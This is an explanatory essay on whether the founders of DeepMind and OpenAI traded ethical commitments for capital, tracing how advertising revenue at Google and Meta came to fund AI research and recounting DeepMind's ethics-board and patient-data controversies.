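# Mephistophelean bargains in AI companies: founders, advertising money and the direction of AI

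## What does it mean to say that AI founders made a Mephistophelean bargain?

A Mephistophelean bargain, more commonly called a Faustian bargain, is a trade in which someone gets power or knowledge now and later gives up something they had said they would keep. Critics of the AI industry say the founders of its best-known companies made such a bargain by giving up ethical commitments to get the money, computing power and reach that large-scale AI needs. They also say much of that money comes from advertising and the personal data behind it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, both wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both thought at first that no technology giant should steer it alone, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI took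 a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

### The story and the comparison

The Faust legend grew up around a German magician of the early sixteenth century. In Christopher Marlowe's play *Doctor Faustus*, from about 1590, a scholar dissatisfied with every respectable field of study signs a contract in his own blood, giving Lucifer his soul in return for twenty-four years of service from the devil Mephistopheles. Faustus wastes much of that service on conjuring tricks and goes to hell when the term ends. Goethe's *Faust*, published in two parts in 1808 and 1832, turns the contract into a bet that Mephistopheles wins only if Faust ever finds a moment so satisfying that he asks it to stay. Faust ruins a young woman, Gretchen, and in old age runs a large land-reclamation scheme, during which Mephistopheles and his men burn down the cottage of an elderly couple who refuse to move. Angels save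 Faust anyway because he never stopped striving.

Three features make the comparison apt. Faust agrees to the bargain willingly; in Marlowe's play, he signs even after Mephistopheles tells him how miserable damnation is. He gets real benefits from it, and he loses his soul only much later, when he has got used to them.

The comparison fits less well when it comes to who is harmed. Marlowe's Faustus loses his own soul, whereas a founder who drops a promise about AI may do very well while people who never agreed to the bargain are harmed. Goethe's version is probably a closer match, because its Faust is a land developer who is forgiven even though cottagers die as a result of his project.

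### Who makes the charge

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, makes the fullest case in her book *Supremacy* (2024). In an extract printed in the Taipei Times, she says Altman and Hassabis each spent years designing unusual legal structures to keep AGI from coming under purely corporate control. But they also wanted to be first, which took money and computing power that only the technology giants had. So, in Olson's words, "they compromised on their noble goals", and control passed to companies that rushed products to the public.

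In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Olson said she saw no "real Machiavellian intent" in either man and described a "gravitational pull" exerted by the big companies. Building AI is expensive, the companies with the money optimise for profit and growth, and the founders' humanitarian aims faded. She added that this was perhaps inevitable in the world as it stands.

That last concession fits the Faust story poorly, because someone pulled into a pit by gravity has not made a bargain. The comparison still works because of the founders' ambition to be first. Building AGI at all may require billions of dollars, but founders choose to want to build it before anyone else, and Olson's extract says that naivety and ego played a part.

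The word "Faustian" comes mostly from people other than Olson, whose argument does not depend on it, and they do not agree on who sold what to whom. BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of Supremacy by Parmy Olson* quotes an endorsement by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry: "Money, power, and a Faustian bargain that may change the world". The publisher Pan Macmillan prints the same line with "Faustian" in square brackets, which usually means an editor supplied the word, so Marcus may have written something else. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* applies the phrase to technology companies in general and their dealings with venture capital. The bookseller Books Mandala advertises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), with the sentence "Faustian bargains abound",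 but this sales copy is not evidence that Mallaby thinks so.

Other writers cast the public as Faust. In Battelle Media's *Tech And Society's Faustian Bargain* (2025), John Battelle argues that society made the deal "with the men behind AI", who take everyone's words and images now and expect to ask forgiveness afterwards. Battelle says that Goethe's Faust repents before heaven admits him, but Faust never repents, which if anything strengthens the comparison. Ed Simon goes further in *Devil's Contract*, his history of the Faustian bargain. According to the Washington Independent Review of Books, he holds that people sign the devil's contract every time they accept a privacy notice. The reviewer reasonably found this overheated, because if every click is a Faustian bargain, the phrase no longer describes anything AI founders in particular did.

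### Three claims in one

The charge against the founders combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- founders traded commitments for scale;
- advertising and personal data supplied the money;
- that money then changed the AI, meaning what researchers study, how much safety-oriented work gets done, and how the products treat their users.

In her book, Olson mainly argues that founders traded commitments for scale. She gives less support to the claim about advertising, because her two central cases differ. Google depends on advertising, and Olson puts its search business at $150 billion. Microsoft's counterpart is a $110 billion cloud business, which rents out computing power. When OpenAI took Microsoft's money, it was dealing with a software company, and ChatGPT had no advertisements until February 2026. Olson could be right about Altman's early years even if advertising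 had little to do with them.

The claim that advertising money changed the AI is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what a lab did with what it would have done with other funding. Investors who put in billions want a return whatever the lab's source of revenue, so rushing out a product to please shareholders is an effect of needing capital. To show the effect of advertising, a critic has to identify something that a lab funded by subscriptions would not have done.

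### How an advertising business works

An advertising business serves two groups at once. Users get a search engine, a social network or a chatbot free or below cost, and advertisers pay to put messages in front of them. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* traces the arrangement back to the penny press, the cheap newspapers that could sell for less than they cost to print because advertisers made up the difference. Online, the platform typically auctions each space as the page loads, and its income is roughly

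$$\text{income} = \text{users} \times \text{advertisements shown to each user} \times \text{average price per advertisement}.$$

Targeting means choosing who sees which advertisement, and it can raise the price of advertising space. Suppose a meal-kit company makes $40 on each new subscriber. If one viewer in 10,000 subscribes, each showing of its advertisement is worth 0.4 cents to the company. If the platform can find people who have just asked for a recipe, and one in 1,000 of them subscribes, each showing is worth 4 cents, and the platform can charge up to ten times as much for the same space.

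An advertising platform usually keeps personal data and sells access to the people the data describe. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* quotes OpenAI as saying that it matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. Shoshana Zuboff, the scholar who made the term "surveillance capitalism" famous, objects to the whole procedure because, she argues, it takes private experience as raw material and turns it into something to trade. She describes the method as "Invented at Google and elaborated at Facebook".

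The formula also explains a worry about design. A platform can show more advertisements to people who stay longer and come back more often, so it has a reason to practise engagement optimisation, which means training or tuning a system to increase clicks, time spent or return visits. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, describes the advertiser as a second customer, and the one with the real money. It expects developers to start shaping users to suit advertisers instead of shaping the tool to suit users. This prediction is based on incentives, but companies also have an incentive to keep users' trust, since a chatbot that people stop trusting soon has no audience to sell. In a post quoted in The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*, OpenAI appeals to this second incentive by promising to put user trust ahead of revenue. Finding out which incentive prevails requires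 looking at products.

### Why frontier AI needs so much capital

Founders could have turned all this down if AGI research were cheap. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months to adjust an enormous number of internal values using huge quantities of text and other data. Every answer the model then gives uses more computing, so a free product costs more to run as it becomes more popular. Staff are expensive too. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that before the sale to Google, larger companies were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times what DeepMind could pay.

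OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of computing power in 2025, at an estimated cost of more than $9 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, which also reports a projection of $115 billion in capital spending by 2029. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Even so, OpenAI burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025, according to Olson (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*.

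A company whose sales triple in a year can still be short of money. The Digital Voice reports Friar's explanation that growth "directly tracks available compute". On that view, the company must pay for chips and data centres before they bring in revenue. Each year's larger sales require a still larger purchase in advance, so the company has to keep raising money.

The list of possible funders is also short, and many of them sell what the money will buy. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round drew $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out computing power, and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to The Deep View's *AI's utopian promise masks a race for power*. Scientific American reports that Microsoft's earlier $10 billion investment consisted mostly of credits for Microsoft's own cloud. A founder who takes such money is choosing a supplier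 and an owner at the same time, which gives the investor much more leverage than an ordinary shareholder has.

### Two rival readings

Some observers see the same history as a reasonable compromise. In Olson's account, as summarised in Publishers Weekly's review of *Supremacy*, Altman reasoned that humanity would benefit from OpenAI building AGI as soon as possible, so the company had to give up a nonprofit form that stood in the way of funding. Hassabis can point to his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded to him and his colleague John Jumper for work done under Google's ownership. People who worked with him also told Reuters (2025) that his pursuit of advanced AI and his desire for control had at times worked against Google's profit interests. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues that Google's ownership, which Hassabis once tried to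 escape, may now be his biggest advantage, because it spares DeepMind the stock-market flotation that its rivals were preparing.

Mallaby offers a more general defence in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. He told Mounk that founders who fear AI and build it anyway are like everybody else on a larger scale, since people are both excited by technology and scared of it, and they "take the trade". This seems right about risk, but it answers only part of the charge, because accepting a danger you have always admitted is different from breaking a promise about how you would handle it.

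The harsher reading is that the founders' ideals were never firm, so they had little to sell. Meredith Whittaker, who left Google and then led the AI Now Institute, said of the big technology companies, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue." A milder suspicion starts from Mallaby's observation that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began by promising to be safe, with the later ones promising to be safer than their predecessors. Such a promise helps a new company recruit and stand out, whether or not anyone means to keep it.

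There is some evidence against this. Olson told Keen On America that DeepMind's founders turned down $800 million from Facebook, which refused them an ethics board with independent members, and took $650 million from Google, which agreed to one. Google had other attractions, including a chief executive, Larry Page, who shared Hassabis's interest in AGI. Still, the founders gave up $150 million, which suggests that the ethics board was more than a slogan to them.

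### A four-part test

To decide between these readings in a particular case, one needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the founder or the company promise beforehand?
2. What did they gain?
3. What did they give up?
4. Could the founder have foreseen the price, or did they have a real alternative?

The question about promises excludes some apparent bargains. OpenAI's founding aim, as quoted by Fortune (2019), was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is a commitment that a company can break. Altman's 2024 remark that advertising combined with AI was "uniquely unsettling" expressed dislike, which is weaker than a commitment. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, sets the remark beside the company's later decision to run advertisements, under the subtitle "Trading Human Rights for Ad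 Dollars". But as The New Republic points out, Altman had not ruled advertisements out. His change of mind is embarrassing, but it does not by itself amount to a Mephistophelean bargain.

Gains and losses need separate entries because a large gain may excuse a broken promise but does not cancel it. It also matters who gave up a safeguard. A founder who waives one has sold it, but if the new owner quietly fails to deliver it, the founder's fault is closer to the naivety Olson describes than to Faust's greed.

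Some founders' foresight can be shown because they wrote the warning themselves. The Economist recounts that Google's founders argued in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users' needs. It is harder to judge whether founders had alternatives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". This is his own account of his own company, but it suggests that a founder could go slower and survive. But in a leaked 2025 memo, quoted by Battelle, Amodei wrote that without capital from the Middle East it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

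## How did advertising come to pay for AI research?

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) described Google, a prototype search engine they had built as doctoral students at Stanford University, partly with public research money. In an appendix, they explained why they distrusted search engines funded by advertising. When someone searched their prototype for "cellular phone", the top result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, because Google's ranking method, PageRank, treats links between web pages much like citations between academic papers. They wrote that a search engine that took money from phone advertisers would have difficulty justifying that result to them.

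Brin and Page worried most about hidden bias. OpenText, an early search engine, had reportedly sold companies the top place for particular queries, which caused an uproar. A search engine could more subtly raise the scores of friendly companies a little and lower those of their competitors, and users would hardly ever find out. Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name, while the airline was paying for an expensive advertisement on that query. They suggested that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want.

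In the appendix, the founders made a forecast and expressed a wish, but they didn't promise to avoid advertising. They conceded that advertisers with something new to sell would always have money to spend, and they ended by calling for a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm". They therefore broke no promise when they started selling advertisements, though the appendix does show foresight.

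### AdWords and the price of a good guess

Google incorporated in 1998, raised $25 million from two venture capital firms in 1999, and first earned money by licensing its search technology to other websites, including Yahoo. Licensing was an alternative to advertising, though probably a much smaller one. In October 2000, during the dot-com crash, Google launched AdWords, a self-service system for placing short text advertisements beside search results. In 2002 it moved AdWords to an auction in which advertisers paid only when someone clicked. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

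An earlier company, GoTo.com, had already auctioned clicks, and it gave the best place to the highest bidder. Google multiplied each bid by the chance that the user would click. Suppose three businesses want the single advertising space above a search for places to stay:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score (bid × click rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | $4 | 1% | 4 cents |
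| Guesthouse | $2 | 4% | 8 cents |
| Campsite | $1 | 6% | 6 cents |

The guesthouse wins, and for each click it pays just enough to stay level with the runner-up:

$$\text{price per click} = \frac{\text{runner-up's score}}{\text{winner's click rate}} = \frac{\$0.06}{0.04} = \$1.50.$$

Four showings in a hundred produce a click, so Google earns an average of 6 cents per showing. If Google had ranked ads by bid alone, the hotel chain would have won and paid the next-highest bid, $2 a click. With one click per hundred showings, Google would have earned 2 cents per showing.

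Now suppose Google's software wrongly estimates the guesthouse's click rate at 2%. The guesthouse's score drops to 4 cents, the campsite wins at about 67 cents a click, and Google earns 4 cents per showing instead of 6. Nobody's bid has changed, but over a billion showings the error costs Google $20 million. Real auctions fill several spaces at once and weigh other things, such as the quality of the page behind the advertisement, but an advertising platform with enough traffic can still earn millions of dollars more from slightly better predictions. Machine learning is a way to make such predictions from large amounts of data.

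This is why advertising companies were hiring machine-learning researchers well before most people had heard of them. Some people worked on both advertising and the AI research that followed. Jeff Dean worked on Google's original system for serving advertisements and in 2011 helped start Google Brain, its deep-learning group. In the early 2000s, Noam Shazeer helped build a language-learning program that Google used to match advertisements to web pages, and he later co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Facebook's engineers published a paper in 2014 on predicting clicks, reporting that a combination of two standard methods beat either one alone by more than 3 percent, a small gain that mattered at Facebook's scale.

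The money still comes from the auction. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from a regulatory filing by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that paid clicks on Google's own sites and apps rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and the average price of a click rose 4%. Combined, these increases amount to growth of about 12%, which matches the growth in Google's revenue from search and related services.

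### What Google promised in 2004

In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, written for the company's sale of shares to the public in 2004, Page told investors that advertising was the main source of revenue. Under the heading "Don't be evil", he also committed Google to keeping its search results "unbiased and objective", taking no payment for them, and labelling advertisements clearly. He compared this to a well-run newspaper, whose advertisers do not influence the articles. The founders' answer to their own appendix was to keep the advertising but separate it from the results.

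As far as anyone has shown, Google has never sold a place in its unpaid results. But the appendix had predicted a less blatant bias, and Google's record on that is worse. Battelle (2007), in *For What It's Worth*, returned to the appendix because of the growing number of advertisements in Google's results and a row over "tips", notices promoting Google's own products. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for giving its own shopping service prominent placement while demoting rival services. This is close to the small factors that Brin and Page had imagined a search engine adding to some results and subtracting from others. In a 2019 email that became evidence in an American antitrust case, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, worried that his team was getting too involved with advertising for the good of the product. Google maintains that advertising does not affect how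 it ranks results. The email doesn't prove otherwise, but it does show that the mixed motives described in the appendix were present inside the company.

Google did, however, drop a promise about personal data. In 2008 it completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick, which placed advertisements on other companies' websites and followed browsers from site to site with cookies, small files that identify a returning visitor. Google promised in its privacy policy not to combine DoubleClick's records with information identifying a person unless that person opted in. In the summer of 2016 it removed that sentence, and the new policy allowed it to link people's activity on other sites to their Google accounts. Google asked existing users to agree first, so it arguably kept the letter of the old promise for them. But it turned the setting on by default for new accounts, which the old wording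 had ruled out.

Page's letter defended Gmail's targeted advertisements, which depended on software reading users' messages, against complaints about privacy. But in 2017 Google stopped using the contents of Gmail messages to choose advertisements. By then it had plenty of other data for choosing them.

### Facebook's shorter path

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 as a network for students. It appealed to early users because they expected only the right people to see their posts. In 2008 he hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had run much of Google's advertising sales, to build the business.

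The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, accused Facebook of repeatedly breaking its privacy promises. It alleged that in December 2009 Facebook had made public some information users had set as private, and that the company had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. The FTC's 2012 order settled those charges without a fine. It required Facebook to get clear consent before overriding people's privacy settings and to submit to outside audits for twenty years.

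In 2019 the agency concluded that Facebook had violated that order and fined it $5 billion, about nine percent of its revenue for the previous year. Among other things, Facebook had taken phone numbers that people supplied for account security and used them for advertising. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it did not change the financial incentives behind the violations. This seems the more important point, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of business if the business is profitable enough. In October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Facebook, now called Meta, to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta plans to appeal.

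Facebook broke its commitments more clearly than Google did. But it had dropped most of them before Zuckerberg had an AI laboratory to pay for, so it is a weaker example of a bargain made for AI.

### Surveillance capitalism and its critics

Zuboff gives these histories a single explanation in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, Google at first used the records of people's searches to improve search. When the dot-com crash made investors impatient, the company discovered that the same records could predict clicks. She calls data collected beyond what the service needs "behavioural surplus", and she argues that companies turn it into predictions and sell them. Her most contested claim is that competition to make more certain predictions leads companies to steer people's behaviour, because behaviour they have caused is the easiest to predict.

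The auction supports the first half of this argument. Better predictions are worth more money, and more data usually improves predictions, although advertisers buy clicks and Google keeps the predictions to itself. The second half needs evidence that the steering works. Cory Doctorow has objected that Zuboff trusts the companies' sales claims about their powers of persuasion too much, and that their real power comes from monopoly. Evgeny Morozov argues that much of what she blames on surveillance is just capitalism. Critics of AI founders may likewise be blaming advertising for what any profit-seeking investor would have wanted.

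Defenders of advertising reply that users benefit greatly from the deal. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked large samples of Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up free online services. The median answer in 2017 was about $17,500 a year for all search engines and about $320 for social media. The search question was hypothetical, and people may well name a large sum for something they can't imagine losing, but even a tenth of $17,500 would be a lot of value from a free product.

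But the survey compares search with no search at all, when the relevant alternative is search paid for in some other way. Much of the benefit would survive that change, at least for people who could afford a subscription. The figure for social media is also harder to interpret as a benefit. In a later experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed, yet on average they would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. People can value a service highly mainly because everyone else is on it. The measured value is therefore a strong argument for free search but a weak one for free social networks, and it doesn't show whether users of either agreed to what happened to their data.

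### The money reaches the laboratories

Google Brain began in 2011 as a small project by Dean, Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado. Its best-known early experiment, in 2012, used 16,000 processor cores and ten million still images from YouTube. One part of the network learned to respond to cats, although nobody had labelled any cats in the images. Few universities could have assembled either the computers or the pictures. Facebook started Facebook AI Research in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The lab published most of its work and gave away software that much of the field still uses.

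DeepMind's case is easier to trace because British companies have to publish accounts. DeepMind made large losses for years after its sale to Google, including £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 another Alphabet company also wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2020 DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million on revenue of £826 million, but that revenue came from other Alphabet companies, at prices agreed within the group. Alphabet was therefore paying for DeepMind in all three years, and nearly all of Alphabet's profit then came from advertising.

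In its *2005 Founders' Letter*, Google told shareholders that it still aimed to devote 70 percent of its resources to search and advertising. Artificial intelligence appealed to Google partly because it could improve both, so the company had a commercial reason to fund AI laboratories.

### How far the advertising money stretches

The accounts of Alphabet and Meta show how much AI their advertising can still pay for. The table's 2025 figures come from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) and Meta's annual results (2026). Alphabet's figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) and Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Meta's figures for that quarter come from Gerut, Meta (2026) and EconoTimes'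 *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Capital spending is what a company pays for lasting equipment, here mostly data centres, servers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capital spending.

| $ billion | Alphabet, 2025 | Alphabet, Q3 2026 | Meta, 2025 | Meta, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 402.8 | 127.6 | 201.0 | 64.6 |
| Advertising revenue | 294.7 | 82.0 | 196.2 | 63.1 |
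| Advertising as share of revenue | 73% | 64% | 98% | 98% |
| Operating profit | 129.0 | 40.6 | 83.3 | 13.0 |
| Capital spending | 91.4 | 51.4 | 72.2 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 73.3 | −9.1 | 43.6 | −2.1 |

In 2025 advertising still comfortably paid for Alphabet's AI research. Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube and the rest of the advertising business, made an operating profit of $139.4 billion, about one and a half times Alphabet's capital spending. Alphabet reported another $16.8 billion of central costs, mainly for AI research shared across the company, equal to about an eighth of the division's profit. Alphabet had enough left over to buy back $45.4 billion of its own shares.

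By the third quarter of 2026 this was no longer true. Capital spending had more than doubled in a year and exceeded the profit of Google Services by about $12 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the previous quarter, for the first time in at least a decade, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). Rijo reports that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter, sold $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares.

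A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading because it depends partly on timing. Customers' unpaid bills, unsold stock and other timing effects absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash, and without them its free cash flow would have been positive by about $8 billion. Some of the stock was probably Google's own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies as complete systems. But over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending of $132 billion still exceeded the $127 billion of cash its businesses generated. The company had also signed contracts to buy another $924 billion of chips, electricity, video rights and other things in future years.

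Cloud computing fills part of the gap. Google Cloud made a profit of $11.1 billion in the quarter, three times as much as a year before. Its share of the combined profit of Alphabet's two profitable divisions rose from 9% in 2025 to 22% in that quarter. Many of the new data centres also serve cloud customers, so not all of the capital spending is for Google's own AI, let alone for research.

Meta has no second business of that size. Its social-media apps made $102.5 billion in 2025, its virtual-reality division lost $19.2 billion, and its long-term debt doubled from $28.8 billion to $58.7 billion. Much of the fall in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 came from a $10 billion charge for a settlement with American states over young people's safety. Gerut puts profit without the charge at $22.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier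 and charged 14% more for each. But capital spending exceeded the cash coming in, and Meta said it would move money from virtual reality to AI and create a new class of stock.

Up to 2025, advertising paid for nearly all of both companies' AI work. Since then it has paid for most of it and made it easier to borrow the rest. Lenders have good reason to trust companies with profits like these, and the interest is still small. Alphabet's came to $736 million in 2025. An AI start-up with no profitable business behind it has to persuade investors on its prospects alone.

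### Posts as training material

Users supply training data as well as attention, often without meaning to. A person who clicks the third search result and doesn't come back gives Google evidence that it was better than the first two, and a machine-learning system can use millions of such choices as training examples. The pictures and text that users post are useful in a more direct way. In 2018 Facebook's researchers trained image-recognition systems on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, using users' hashtags as free but imprecise labels.

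Training a language model on someone's posts raises a different consent problem from ad targeting because it is harder to undo. A company can delete an advertising profile, but training makes small changes to a huge number of the model's internal values, which everyone else's posts also shape. Deleting a post afterwards does not change the model, and there is no inexpensive, reliable way to remove one person's contribution without retraining.

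In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, and on their conversations with its assistant. It had shelved an earlier version of the plan in 2024 at the request of the Irish data regulator. People could object through a form, and Meta said it would not use private messages. Noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, argued that European law required Meta to ask permission first. Meta replied that it had a "legitimate interest" in the data, which the law accepts as an alternative to consent, and that Google and OpenAI had already used Europeans' data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop the training, partly because the posts were public and people could opt out.

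The ruling may be right in law, but users still have a fair complaint. Somebody who posted holiday pictures publicly in 2010 accepted that strangers might see them, and perhaps that Facebook would sell advertising beside them. They could not have considered a use that did not exist yet, and they had less chance than any other party to the arrangement to foresee how their pictures would be used.

AI products now also supply data for advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them, though not in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

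### Do advertising profits protect research?

Advertising money can be a temptation, but it might also protect a laboratory from commercial pressure. A laboratory with a rich parent company doesn't have to raise money every year, so it can spend a decade on a problem with no obvious customer, and it doesn't have to press its users for revenue. When asked in January 2026 about OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Hassabis said Google felt no immediate need to do the same in its own assistant, Gemini.

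There are good arguments for this arrangement. DeepMind lost nearly half a billion pounds a year while it worked on protein folding, and Google kept paying. Few start-ups can lose money for that long without their investors demanding a product. In his 2004 letter, Page had told investors to expect risky projects, giving the example of one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. The share structure strengthened his position, since the founders' shares carried ten votes each, and together with the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, they would hold 37.6% of the votes after the sale.

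Google could keep Gemini free of advertisements because it had revenue from search, but in search it had been putting advertisements alongside AI-written answers since 2024. Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and had a capable chatbot by 2021, but the company did not release one to the public until ChatGPT put it under pressure to do so. Managers said a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation. Critics suspect that Google was protecting its advertising revenue, because a single good answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. That would fit the argument in the 1998 appendix, but the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. If the critics are right, advertising money can also slow AI down, since it delayed a product that many safety advocates wish had come even later.

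Meta's researchers had less protection than Google's. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at the research laboratory LeCun had founded, but kept hiring for a newer team building its most advanced models. LeCun left soon afterwards. Advertising revenue was growing by more than 20% a year at the time, so a shortage of money can't explain the cuts. Meta's priorities had changed, and its wealth had never obliged it to keep paying for open-ended research.

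Other kinds of profit can also protect a laboratory. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, and Microsoft has long paid for basic research out of software sales. DeepMind was protected because its owner, Alphabet, had a large surplus and was willing to spend it. In the middle of 2026 that surplus disappeared, at least for two quarters. Hassabis had said "immediate" in January, when Alphabet's latest accounts showed $73 billion of free cash flow for the year.

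## What did DeepMind's founders give up when they sold to Google?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, when it was three years old and had no product on the market. Google never confirmed the price. IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021) gives a reported price of $600 million, while Olson gives $650 million. Facebook had offered more than either. Google accepted the conditions that an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's technology and that nobody would use it for military or surveillance purposes.

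In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract for the promised board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. But neither company published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Google was following the agreement.

### The ethics board

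*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, describes what happened next. DeepMind had wanted powerful outsiders who understood AI on the board, and one of them was Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The meeting failed, and the board did not meet again. Emails later released in a lawsuit show that Musk had been discussing a rival laboratory with Sam Altman since that spring. The two announced OpenAI in December.

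Google was reorganising at the time into a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet, and DeepMind's founders saw a chance to make DeepMind a separate company. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet could no longer have directed DeepMind on its own, because either side would have needed the votes of two independents for a majority.

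The founders also considered leaving, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to support them if they did. That would have covered about a year and a half of losses at DeepMind's 2018 rate of roughly $630 million a year. They would also have had to leave behind Google's computers and whatever code Google owned. The threat of leaving was probably enough to get Alphabet to negotiate, but not to make it give in.

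Google did negotiate with DeepMind, and by 2018 they had a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal, that gave DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. That was $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2018 loss. But the deal fell through when Sundar Pichai, who had run Google since 2015 and also took over Alphabet in December 2019, refused to let DeepMind leave. DeepMind's leaders, who had been asking for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, told their staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, as Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal the following month. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, and had it build Gemini.

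Advertising explains very little of this. Any owner, whatever it sold, would hesitate to spend $15 billion on a laboratory while holding three votes out of nine. The talks ended more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, which weakens the argument that Google wanted to keep DeepMind to defend its search business against chatbots. If anything, advertising revenue made the founders' plan more plausible, because few other companies could have afforded to consider it.

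The founders' own mistake was to sell first and negotiate for independence afterwards, when they had little left to withhold except their work. In 2014, with Facebook bidding against Google, they could have insisted on settling who sat on the board, how often it met and who could enforce its decisions. They may have tried, but the agreement is secret, so it is impossible to say.

### Patient records

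In 2015 DeepMind agreed to build an app called Streams for the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service. Streams warned doctors and nurses when a patient's kidneys were at risk of failing. The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million people without properly telling them, and most of them had nothing wrong with their kidneys. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, ruled that the trust had broken data-protection law. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the health service and its rules on patient data were.

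In 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of unpaid outside reviewers who could question its health team, commission audits and publish what they found. Suleyman, who ran the health work, also promised that DeepMind would never link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services. In June 2018 the panel asked how DeepMind Health was supposed to make money for Alphabet, and warned that the business might gain too much power over the hospitals that depended on it.

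Five months later Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team, and the panel closed. The stated reason was that a panel designed for a British unit of DeepMind did not suit a global health business. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free deal, called the move a broken promise because Streams was about to become a Google product. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and that nothing would happen to the data without their agreement.

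DeepMind was right on a narrow reading, since nobody has shown that Google connected the records to people's accounts or used them to sell advertisements. But the promise had reassured people largely because DeepMind was separate from Google, and DeepMind could not guarantee that it would stay separate. The panel, which lasted a little over two years, was also a real loss, because it was the only body overseeing DeepMind that had criticised the company in public.

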